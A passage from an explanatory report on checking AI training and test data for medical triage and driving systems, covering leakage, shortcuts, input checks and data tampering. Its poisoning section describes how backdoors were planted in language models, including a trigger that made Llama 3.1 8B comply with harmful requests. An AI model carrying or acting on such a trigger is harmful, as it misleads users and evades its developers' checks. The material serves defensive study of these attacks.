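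If 12 of the 600 labels checked are wrong, the error rate is 2%, and a dataset of 60,000 labels has about 1,200 errors. Correcting only those 12 barely improves it, so the auditors need to find out what they have in common. If nine came from the same annotator or the same version of the labelling software, the team can recheck everything from that source. It then has to draw a new sample to measure the improvement, because the original 600 labels have already been corrected and no longer represent the rest of the dataset.

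## Splitting data and catching leakage and shortcuts

A test set with perfect labels can still make a model look better than it is. If a test patient also appears in the training data, or a test drive follows a street that the training cars recorded, the model can score well by memorizing that patient or street. Leakage like this occurs when information from the test data, or from the answer itself, gets into training. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the dataset but not reliably elsewhere, such as the drain beside a collapsed lung. A good split prevents most leakage but does not remove shortcuts, because they occur in both the training and test data.

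### Dividing by patient, hospital, street and date

Developers often assign images to sets at random, for example 70% to training and 30% to testing. This makes for a fair test only if the images are unrelated. Suppose a patient in intensive care has ten X-rays. The chance that all ten end up in the same set is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%, so the patient will almost certainly appear in both. The model can then match the patient's ribs or pacemaker and reproduce the label from training.

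Developers should therefore put all of a patient's scans in the same set. A program can choose the set from the patient's identity number, so that a new scan always joins the patient's earlier ones. Holding back all the data from one hospital for testing shows how well the model works with unfamiliar scanners and staff. Testing on the latest months of data imitates real use, and *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends a strict division by date. Dividing by date can conflict with keeping each patient in one set. If a patient has scans from both before and after the cut-off date, the developer has to leave some of them out.

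For road recordings, engineers keep all frames from a drive in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Separate drives along one street also share its buildings and lane markings, so engineers divide the map into areas and assign each area to one set. They split a drive only if it crosses a boundary between areas. As in medicine, they can keep the newest recordings for the final test.

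Splitting by area can change the mix of scenes. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) split a four-city dataset this way, and Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rose from 34% to 56%. Other splitting rules can leave out a whole group, as happened with children in SMIRK's training data. After splitting, developers need to check each set against its requirements again.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. All six who built models had encountered leakage, in some cases in their own or academic projects, and most attributed it to how the data was split. One had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them 70/30 at random. The two verification engineers had never come across a case at work, which is a weakness because they check the finished models.

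Leakage can occur even when the training and test sets do not overlap. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a triage tool on the same 200 patients with collapsed lungs, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%. The best will score about 94% by luck, or somewhat less if the versions tend to miss the same patients. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this reuse of test data multi-test leakage. Teams can avoid it by using validation data to choose between versions.

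### The same patient on both sides

Having the same patients in both the training and test data can account for most of a model's apparent skill. *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 30% to 50%.

*Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* measured the effect more directly, though not for a diagnosis. Its models predicted whether a piece of a patient's tumour would grow in a mouse, and researchers had often made several attempts with the same tumour. The AUC was 0.68 when the team split the attempts at random, but fell to about 0.55, barely better than chance, when it kept all attempts with the same tumour together.

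Leakage can also inflate scores on driving data. In a 2024 experiment, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* deliberately added leakage to a clean split of the Cirrus driving dataset. The object detector's scores rose by more than 12% at each of two steps.

### Streets that the model already knows

Street overlap between training and test data has had its clearest effect in online mapping, where a model uses a car's sensors to draw the surrounding lane lines, kerbs and crossings without a stored map. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) checked two public datasets that most researchers used for this task. In nuScenes, 85% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 42% in Argoverse 2. The datasets' makers had designed these splits mainly for detecting and tracking moving objects.

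Lilja and colleagues then divided both datasets by area and retrained the models. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, the best camera-based model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2. On Argoverse 2 it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. A model trained on the original nuScenes split had drawn a side road hidden from every camera. Neighbouring frames also inflated the scores. When MapTRv2 was trained on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one.

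Memorisation does not explain all of that fall, because unfamiliar areas also have unfamiliar road layouts. In *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026) separated the two effects by comparing places near the training data with distant places whose road shapes were similarly familiar. MapTRv2's typical error was 25% larger at the distant places, and another model's was 57% larger. Errors also grew as road shapes became less familiar, and they were more closely related to shape than to distance.

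Researchers were slow to stop using the original nuScenes split. In November 2025, *Polymap* noted that most existing methods still used it. By October 2026, *MapLightning* was using the split by Lilja and colleagues as its default. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports scores of 84.4 on the original split and 54.7 on a geographically separate one for a model that also uses aerial images. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a new dataset with gaps of 40 to 50 metres between sets. Cameras on two cars that far apart may still see some of the same buildings, so a separate district is safer for a final test.

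### Planners that remember the road

Poh and colleagues tested whether remembering streets also helps end-to-end driving models. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a planner a recorded scene and simulates the path the planner chooses for the next four seconds. The score, out of 100, reflects collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. In the original split, 89.6% of test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene.

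The team trained two versions of each planner, one on the original split and one on a geographically separate split, and tested both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the first had often trained on other drives past the same places.

| Planner | Original split | Geographic split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
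| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

DiffusionDrive's score fell by 6.9 points at places where a training car had passed and by only 0.7 elsewhere, which is strong evidence that it had memorized those places. Testing both versions on the same scenes was essential. When the team scored each version on its own split's test set, LTF's drop shrank to 0.3 points because the two test sets differed in difficulty.

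Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached a different conclusion three months earlier. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it on a newer version of NAVSIM that includes artificially rendered views. DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. The planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the drop probably has nothing to do with recognising streets. Nobody has yet settled whether remembering streets also helps planners on rendered views.

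Overlap between training and test streets may also matter for a pedestrian detector. *MapLightning* and *Polymap* both treat it as a smaller problem for object detection, because the cars and people on a street change between visits. But when Poh and colleagues retrained the SparseDrive model on a geographic split of nuScenes, its average precision for objects fell from 41.8 to 32.8. The test scenes also changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from leakage, but splitting a pedestrian dataset by place is a sensible precaution.

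### Processing before the split

Before training a model on tabular medical data, developers fill in missing values, put measurements on a common scale and choose which predictors to keep. If few patients in the data have the disease, developers may also oversample those patients by copying their records or generating artificial ones. SMOTE, a common method, creates an artificial record by blending the records of two similar real patients. If developers run SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets, an artificial record in the training set may be partly derived from the record of a patient in the test set.

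Estimates of how much leakage inflates performance vary widely. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) cites an audit in which processing the data before splitting it raised the AUC by up to 0.05, enough to make the worse of two models look like the better one. In the tumour experiment, filling gaps, scaling and choosing predictors on the whole dataset raised the AUC by only 0.007.

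The effect was much larger in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, which classified social media posts. The strongest model had an F1 score of 0.96 when the researchers cut long posts into pieces and oversampled them before splitting the data, but 0.67 when they split the data first. A simpler model's score dropped only from 0.69 to 0.66, probably because it was less able to memorise the copies.

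The difference probably depends on how much each step reveals about individual cases. A median calculated from 10,000 patients hardly changes if 3,000 of them are test patients, but copying a test patient into the training set reveals that patient's entire record. Choosing predictors using the test data can also seriously distort test results when there are thousands of candidates and few patients, because some will match the test labels by chance.

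*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* follows a safe order. The researchers split the data first, calculated medians and scales from the training data alone, applied them to both sets, and then oversampled only the training data. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* instead recommends filling in missing values separately within each set. This also keeps the sets apart, but it does not match clinical use, where patients arrive one at a time, so there is no test set to calculate a median from.

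### Predictors that contain the answer

Van de Putte and Speeckaert (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, reviewed 57 papers on models for chronic kidney disease. They judged 49 to be at high risk of bias, seven at low risk and one at unclear risk. Leakage was one reason for the high risk, but many studies were also small or came from a single hospital, and fewer than 10% tested their model on independent data.

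In several studies, the predictors included information used to make the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose kidney disease partly from a filtration rate, which they usually calculate from blood creatinine, so a model that receives the creatinine level can largely repeat that calculation. One model in the review was right 92.5% of the time when it used only measurements that people can take at home, and more than 99% with laboratory values. The lower figure is better evidence of whether the model could find people who have not had a blood test.

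Other leaks come from fields that staff fill in after the diagnosis, such as a treatment code. *A leakage-aware entropy screening protocol for structured biomarker panel evaluation* reports AUCs close to 1.0 for several ovarian cancer models that used every numeric field, and about 0.70 after the researchers restricted the predictors. They attribute the higher AUCs to administrative fields and fields recorded after the outcome. The restriction may also have removed legitimate information, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

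Developers can find such fields by listing when staff normally record each predictor, and can then remove any that would not exist when the tool runs. An implausibly good score is also a warning sign. One engineer told Babu and colleagues that a model had done unexpectedly well on scenarios for which the team had little data.

### Drains, hospital marks and a planner without cameras

Like a treatment code, a chest drain reveals the diagnosis, because doctors insert it after they have found the collapsed lung. In the ChestX-ray14 test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Suppose 5% of the other X-rays showed one too. A program that only looked for drains would then have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. For a program that answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the two, here 0.875. The real model's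 overall AUC was almost the same, at 0.87, although it also had some success on X-rays without drains. Li and colleagues tested medical foundation models and found that these larger models still use this shortcut.

A model can also learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The images differed in small ways, such as in the metal markers that radiographers use to show left and right. A separate model could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.931 on X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

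Löwens and colleagues documented a shortcut in the driving model DrivoR by replacing its camera input with stored image features from earlier drives past the same spot. The model also received the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command, but it could not detect a pedestrian who was there at the time. It still scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

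The car's starting speed and acceleration often revealed that the human driver had already begun to brake. Each test also lasted only four seconds, so cautious driving avoided most collisions. On Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes and staged conflicts, the score fell from 61.0 with cameras to 34.7 without them. A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that a planner will react to a child in the road, although the experiment does not prove that ordinary planners ignore their cameras.

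### Searching for duplicates

A duplicate search should come first because it takes the least effort. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay almost the same when someone resizes or brightens an image. A program compares the codes across the training and test sets and lists close matches. Comparing patient ID numbers is not enough, particularly in merged datasets of unknown origin, because one patient may have several.

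Finding near-duplicates requires a more flexible search. The engineers Babu and colleagues interviewed used CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, to find images with similar numbers. They also grouped recordings by GPS position, which can catch two drives along a street in opposite directions even though the images look different. Chest X-rays present the reverse problem because different patients' X-rays look alike. Developers can set the similarity threshold by running the search on known pairs from the same patient.

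*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) recommends removing the matches from the training set if possible, and otherwise from the test set. Removing them from the training set leaves the test set unchanged, so earlier results remain comparable, but the developer has to retrain the model.

### Hiding the part that matters

The next check is to train a model without the evidence it is supposed to use. For the triage tool, developers could black out the lungs on every X-ray, or train only on the patient's age and position, the hospital and the make of scanner. For the pedestrian detector, they could cut out the pedestrians, fill the holes with background and test whether a model can still tell which scenes contained them. They should cut and fill similar holes in the other scenes, or the model may learn to spot the editing.

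A good score from such a model shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that the real tool uses it. Some of these clues are legitimate, such as age, which affects the risk of many diseases. To test the tool itself, developers can change one clue at a time, for example by digitally removing the drain from an X-ray and checking whether the tool's score falls. If it does, they need more training images without drains.

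### Results by subgroup

Developers should then report results separately for each group in which a shortcut would fail, such as patients without a drain or pedestrians on streets that no training car visited. They should also report results by age, sex, scanner and hospital ward. Van de Putte and Speeckaert describe a kidney-disease model based on urine test strips that had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 in two independent groups. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUC did not exceed 0.80. Older people are at higher risk of the disease, so the overall result overstated the model's performance for many of the people most likely to need the test.

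Small groups give uncertain results, and testing many groups produces false alarms. If a team compares 20 groups at 95% confidence, it should expect about one apparent difference by chance. It should therefore name the groups it considers most important before testing, and collect new cases to check any surprising result.

### Testing at an unseen hospital or city

The last check is the most expensive, but it can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. Yet it raised alerts in 18% of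 all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests that leakage was part of the problem. The model did about as well as chance when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of its accuracy probably came from tests and treatments that doctors had already ordered.

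Testing a model at one external hospital is still weak evidence of how it will perform at others, especially if it passes. More patients from Michigan would make the Michigan result more precise but would add little information about a hospital in Texas. The sample size for judging performance across hospitals is the number of hospitals tested. By the exact bound used earlier for tests without failures, a tool that passes at one randomly chosen hospital could still fail at up to 95% of hospitals. After five passes the limit is 45%, and after ten it is 26%. Developers usually test at partner hospitals, which are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is greater. A hospital's scanners or patients can also change after the test, and only later monitoring can detect this.

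MapTRv2's score also varied by city, from 40.5 to 48.8, when Lilja and colleagues held out different cities from Argoverse 2. A company that tested in only one of these cities could easily have overestimated or underestimated the model's performance.

The same shortcut may also work at a second site. If most of that site's archived X-rays of collapsed lungs were taken after treatment, a program that relies on drains will pass there too. Assessors should therefore choose sites that differ from the first in any feature that earlier checks made them suspect. For the triage tool, that could be an emergency department that X-rays patients before anyone inserts a drain.

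## Protecting data from tampering

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how a model behaves. Someone with access to the data could change labels, delete images or add misleading clues. Some misleading clues, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, can be present without any tampering.

Tampering can do more harm than accidental damage because an attacker can choose which data to alter. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training X-rays show a collapsed lung. A disk fault that makes 100 random images unreadable will destroy about two of these, but an attacker who chooses which 100 images to spoil can destroy half of the collapsed-lung X-rays. Accidental damage also tends to leave traces, such as files that won't open, whereas a careful attacker makes changes that pass the routine checks.

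Joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and American, British and New Zealand agencies gives a rule of thumb for systems in use: a slow decline in performance probably reflects natural change in the data, while an abrupt one more likely indicates an attack (ASD's ACSC, 2025). The rule is weak because attackers could shift a device's inputs slightly over time, as the FDA warned in draft guidance from January 2025, and because some poisoning causes no decline in ordinary performance.

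### Who could change the data

| Point in the pipeline | Who could alter data there | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets and websites | anyone who can edit, upload or take over a source | images, text and labels |
| Labelling | a contractor's staff, or whoever controls the labelling software | labels and boxes |
| Storage and training | engineers, administrators, or an intruder with their passwords | anything, including the test data |
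| Over-the-air uploads | someone who controls a car's computer | recordings, times and positions |
| Hospital image archive | staff, maintenance firms, or an intruder on the network | scans, patient details and reports |

Some very large public image collections are only lists of web links, so the images can change after the curators have checked them. ASD's ACSC estimates that an attacker can often gain enough control to poison such a collection for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. This threatens general-purpose models more than a triage tool trained on one hospital's scans, but a developer may build the tool on a general-purpose model.

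A manufacturer can check which car uploaded a recording over the air, but an attacker who controls a car's computer can send false recordings under that car's identity. Someone could also stage a misleading scene in front of a car's camera, without altering any file.

Attackers can also change medical scans convincingly. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add lung tumours to CT scans and remove real ones. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. Even after the team told them, they misdiagnosed 60% and 87% of these scans, respectively. With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that it could intercept scans on the hospital's internal network. A changed scan could harm the patient and, if it stayed in the archive, cause errors in a model later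 trained on it.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

The crudest data poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so ordinary tests reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally unless the input contains an unusual feature, called the trigger. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the answer the attacker wants.

A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody has planted. Developers can't test for it the way they test for reliance on chest drains, because they don't know what the trigger looks like and their test data probably doesn't contain it.

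In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation, and models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one version of the attack, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, using 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

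That increase is modest, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing scores could not have told them apart. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but its F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

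If attackers always had to control a fixed share of the data, larger training sets would be harder to poison. At a share of 0.001%, attackers would need 40,000 such articles instead of 2,000 to poison a model trained on two trillion tokens. To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

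A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports that Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, considers this backdoor low-risk and does not know whether the method could produce more serious effects. But Souly and colleagues did produce a more serious effect during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

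Medical developers fine-tune models too. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used real patient data to test models on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and found that poisoned fine-tuning data could manipulate both open and proprietary models.

The number of poisoned examples does not always determine how well an attack works. The forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. The researchers concluded that the share of poisoned examples mattered, but this comparison alone does not rule out that the effect had already levelled off at 2,000.

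### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor in small models. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of other digits. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. That rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. The classifier almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

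According to Clarke and colleagues, the digits 0 to 4 always appear with a patch and the label "7" in the poisoned images, so either the digit or the patch could account for the label. Clean images of the same digits don't have that label, which rules out the digit, so the model learns to respond to the patch.

The effect also appeared in language models. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but each request included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data but lack the trigger. Unrelated data alone did not produce the effect.

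ASD's ACSC recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest this may do little. Clarke and colleagues showed that it can backfire, and their results also cast doubt on testing each supplier's data separately. A developer might train a trial model on one hospital's X-rays, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by adding X-rays from other hospitals. Clarke and colleagues did not test X-rays or road scenes, so the size of this risk in medicine and transport is unknown.

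### Medical images and lidar

Researchers already study backdoors in medical imaging models. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) cites an attack that worked across three medical imaging benchmarks and notes that hospital security teams have few ready-made tools for detecting such attacks.

In driving, *Mirage* (Parsons, 2026) poisoned 0.5% of the training data for PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in lidar recordings. The detector then assigned the attacker's chosen class to 73% of objects that carried the trigger, but otherwise performed almost normally. The poisoned examples had correct labels, so a label audit would not have revealed them. A car may still brake for a misclassified object, but the class affects the car's prediction of how the object will move.

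*MOBA* (2025) considers an attacker who alters a small part of a public lidar dataset and later places a physical trigger on the road. The attacker needs no access to the carmaker's systems. A carmaker that trains only on its own fleet's recordings is less exposed to this attack, but it still has to protect those recordings during upload and in storage.

These poisoning results all come from laboratory attacks on models that no patient or road user relied on. An attack on a clinical or driving system in use could still have gone unnoticed, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and the wrong answer it then causes can look like an ordinary mistake.

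### Defences and their gaps

Developers can start by limiting who may change data. Most people who work with a dataset only need to read it, and a labelling contractor can submit labels without being able to overwrite images. Access control keeps out many outsiders and prevents some accidents, but it does not stop an engineer who misuses legitimate access or an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password.

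Hashes and signatures expose changes that access control failed to prevent. A cryptographic hash of an image changes completely if one pixel does, unlike the perceptual hashes used to find duplicates. The team stores a hash for every file, then recalculates them all before training and checks that they match. An attacker who can alter a file might also replace its stored hash, so the person who approves a dataset version signs the list of hashes with a secret digital key. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping signed records in a log that people can add to but not rewrite, and stopping the training run if the check fails.

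A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the hash was calculated, but not that the file was accurate then. If an intruder adds a tumour to a CT scan on its way to the archive, and the archive then hashes the scan, every later check will pass. Signing the scan inside the scanner would make much of this tampering detectable. DICOM, the standard format for hospital images, supports digital signatures, but few hospitals use them. Signing images inside a car's camera would likewise reveal later changes to them, but not whether the scene had been staged.

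Some attackers alter the test data instead of the model. Suppose a triage tool must find 93% of collapsed lungs but finds only 183 of 203, or 90.1%. If an employee relabels ten of the missed cases as normal, the score becomes 183 of 193, or 94.8%, and the tool passes. Companies can make this harder by separating duties, so that the people who train a model cannot edit its test labels and nobody can approve their own changes. This fails if two people collude or if the reviewer approves changes without looking at them.

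Suppliers need checks as well. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, although researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web. ASD's ACSC suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a certificate cannot cover tampering that the supplier hasn't noticed.

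Sampling a supplier's labels may not reveal tampering either. If one worker deliberately changes 250 of 100,000 labels, an audit of 600 labels has a 22% chance of including none of them, and on average it will include one or two. These would be hard to notice in a sample that already contains 12 ordinary errors.

Outlier screening may find poisoned examples that a random sample misses. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* combines two established methods that use the numbers a trained model calculates internally for each image. Among images with the same label, the poisoned ones may form a small separate group. But X-rays of patients lying down may also form one, and deleting it would remove cases the tool needs, so people have to inspect what the screening program flags. Given Clarke and colleagues' findings, developers should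 screen the combined training data as well as each delivery.

A trusted test set contains cases whose origin and labels the team has verified, stored where the people who build the model cannot change them. It can reveal poisoning that damages performance broadly, and the team can use it to compare versions of the model on the same cases after each retraining. It will miss a backdoor unless it contains the trigger, just as the medical benchmarks missed the misinformation in the models that Alber and colleagues poisoned.

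If tampering comes to light after release, the developer needs to be able to use its lineage records to restore an earlier model while it removes the altered files and retrains. This works only if the developer has kept the old versions and knows when the tampering began. Without that date, it may restore a model that has the same backdoor. Continuing to train the affected model on clean data is a poor substitute, because the backdoor weakened only slowly when Souly and colleagues tried this. A developer that adapted another company's foundation model usually cannot retrain the original.

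### AAMI CR515 and the vehicle rules

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) writes standards and guidance for medical devices. Its *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), usually cited as AAMI CR515:2025, is a report on security threats specific to medical AI. It covers 15 types of threat, including poisoned training data and compromised software from suppliers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. AAMI (2026) said it published a "consensus report" instead of a full standard because the threats were developing so quickly.

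The FDA's database entry recognising CR515 is dated 22 December 2025, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 19 February. Recognition lets manufacturers cite the report in their applications but doesn't oblige them to follow it, though in practice they may have little choice. Hogan Lovells has noticed a dramatic increase in FDA questions about matters such as data poisoning, even for devices whose only connection is a USB port.

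In the trade magazine *24×7*, Arnett quotes the compliance consultant Eric Henry, who has seen the FDA copy text from optional standards into letters listing an application's deficiencies. Henry criticises CR515 for not making clear how its advice fits the design controls manufacturers already use. Two manufacturers could both cite it after doing quite different work. He suggests that hospitals ask manufacturers which threats they modelled, what they assumed about the data and how they test updates.

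The FDA's draft guidance lists data poisoning as a risk. The FDA suggests countering it by validating and authenticating data, screening for anomalies and checking cryptographic hashes. These measures are examples in a non-binding draft, and they have the gaps described above.

For vehicles, the main rules are two United Nations regulations adopted in 2020, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers and from the servers that exchange data with their cars. Regulation 156 requires them to protect software updates from tampering and keep track of the software in each vehicle type. The United States does not apply either regulation.

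Neither regulation, as adopted, sets specific requirements for training datasets. A carmaker could show that a new pedestrian detector reached every car unaltered, even if someone had poisoned the recordings used to train it. ISO/PAS 8800 does include integrity among the properties a dataset should have. An assessor can therefore ask whether the carmaker's risk analysis under Regulation 155 also covers its labelling firms, its dataset storage and the recordings its cars upload.

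## Checking live inputs and monitoring after release

A model produces a score for almost any input of the right size. If a hospital archive sends a knee X-ray to a chest X-ray triage tool, the tool may mark it "routine" because it has no output for "not a chest". Developers therefore use a separate program to check whether each input is fit to use before it reaches the model. They also need to monitor the inputs as a group after release, because a hospital's patients or a city's streets can change without any single image looking wrong.

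### Checks before the model acts

When an input fails a check, the system can abstain, fall back on another source, hand over to a person or, in a car, slow down. The right response depends on how much time is left to act and whether anyone else is monitoring the situation.

| Check | Example of a fault | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Format | a knee X-ray, or an image with black and white reversed | abstain and mark the scan "not assessed" |
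| Units | glucose in mmol/l in a field meant for mg/dl | reject the value until the laboratory confirms the unit |
| Missing or late values | yesterday's blood test shown as current | fall back on a model that does not need the value, or abstain |
| Image quality | an X-ray that cuts off the top of the lungs | abstain and ask for a repeat while the patient is still there |
| Sensor calibration | a camera knocked one degree out of line | fall back on the other sensors, slow down and request a repair |
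| Clock agreement | lidar and camera a tenth of a second apart | stop merging the two, use each separately and slow down |
| Blocked camera | mud, glare or thick fog | clean the lens, slow down, and hand over or stop if the view stays poor |

A simple range check can miss unit errors. One mmol/l of glucose is 18 mg/dl, so a normal value of 5.5 mmol/l should appear as 99 mg/dl. If 5.5 arrives in the mg/dl field, the check will reject it, because hardly anyone could be alive with so little glucose. But a dangerously high 30 mmol/l (540 mg/dl) would appear as 30 mg/dl, which is dangerously low but possible. The check would accept it, and the software would recommend sugar for a patient who needs insulin. The laboratory should send the unit with every value, and the software should check both.

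A missing value can do similar damage if the software fills the gap with an average without telling staff, because the sickest patient on the ward then appears to have an ordinary result. Sepsis models are particularly vulnerable to missing data because they combine vital signs, laboratory results, medication records and nursing notes, each from a different hospital system. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model that needs only six vital signs. A hospital could keep a model like that as a backup for when the laboratory feed fails, provided it had tested the backup too.

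The position error caused by a calibration fault grows with distance. A camera that points one degree to the side misplaces a pedestrian 30 metres away by about half a metre, enough to make someone on the kerb appear to be in the road, or the reverse. Software can detect the fault by checking whether edges in the camera image still line up with edges in the lidar points.

A car that slows down must slow enough to stop within the distance at which it can recognise a hazard. The car from the dusk example needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If fog prevents it from recognising a child more than 15 metres away, it has to drive at no more than 36 km/h.

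Users have to be able to tell when a tool has abstained. If the triage software leaves a scan it could not assess unmarked in the ordinary queue, a radiologist will assume the tool found nothing. Performance figures should also count abstentions. If a tool abstains on 20 of 200 scans showing a collapsed lung and detects 170 of the other 180, its sensitivity is 94% on the scans it assessed but 85% on all 200. The 20 may well be blurred bedside images, where the tool was needed most.

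### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The largest public case about a failed input check involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

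The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. When it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it reviewed either did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

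So the detector and the program meant to catch its failures often failed together. Correlated errors also make two sensors less safe than their separate miss rates suggest, but the problem is worse here because both programs depend on the same cameras. The sun would not have dazzled a radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", though the title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

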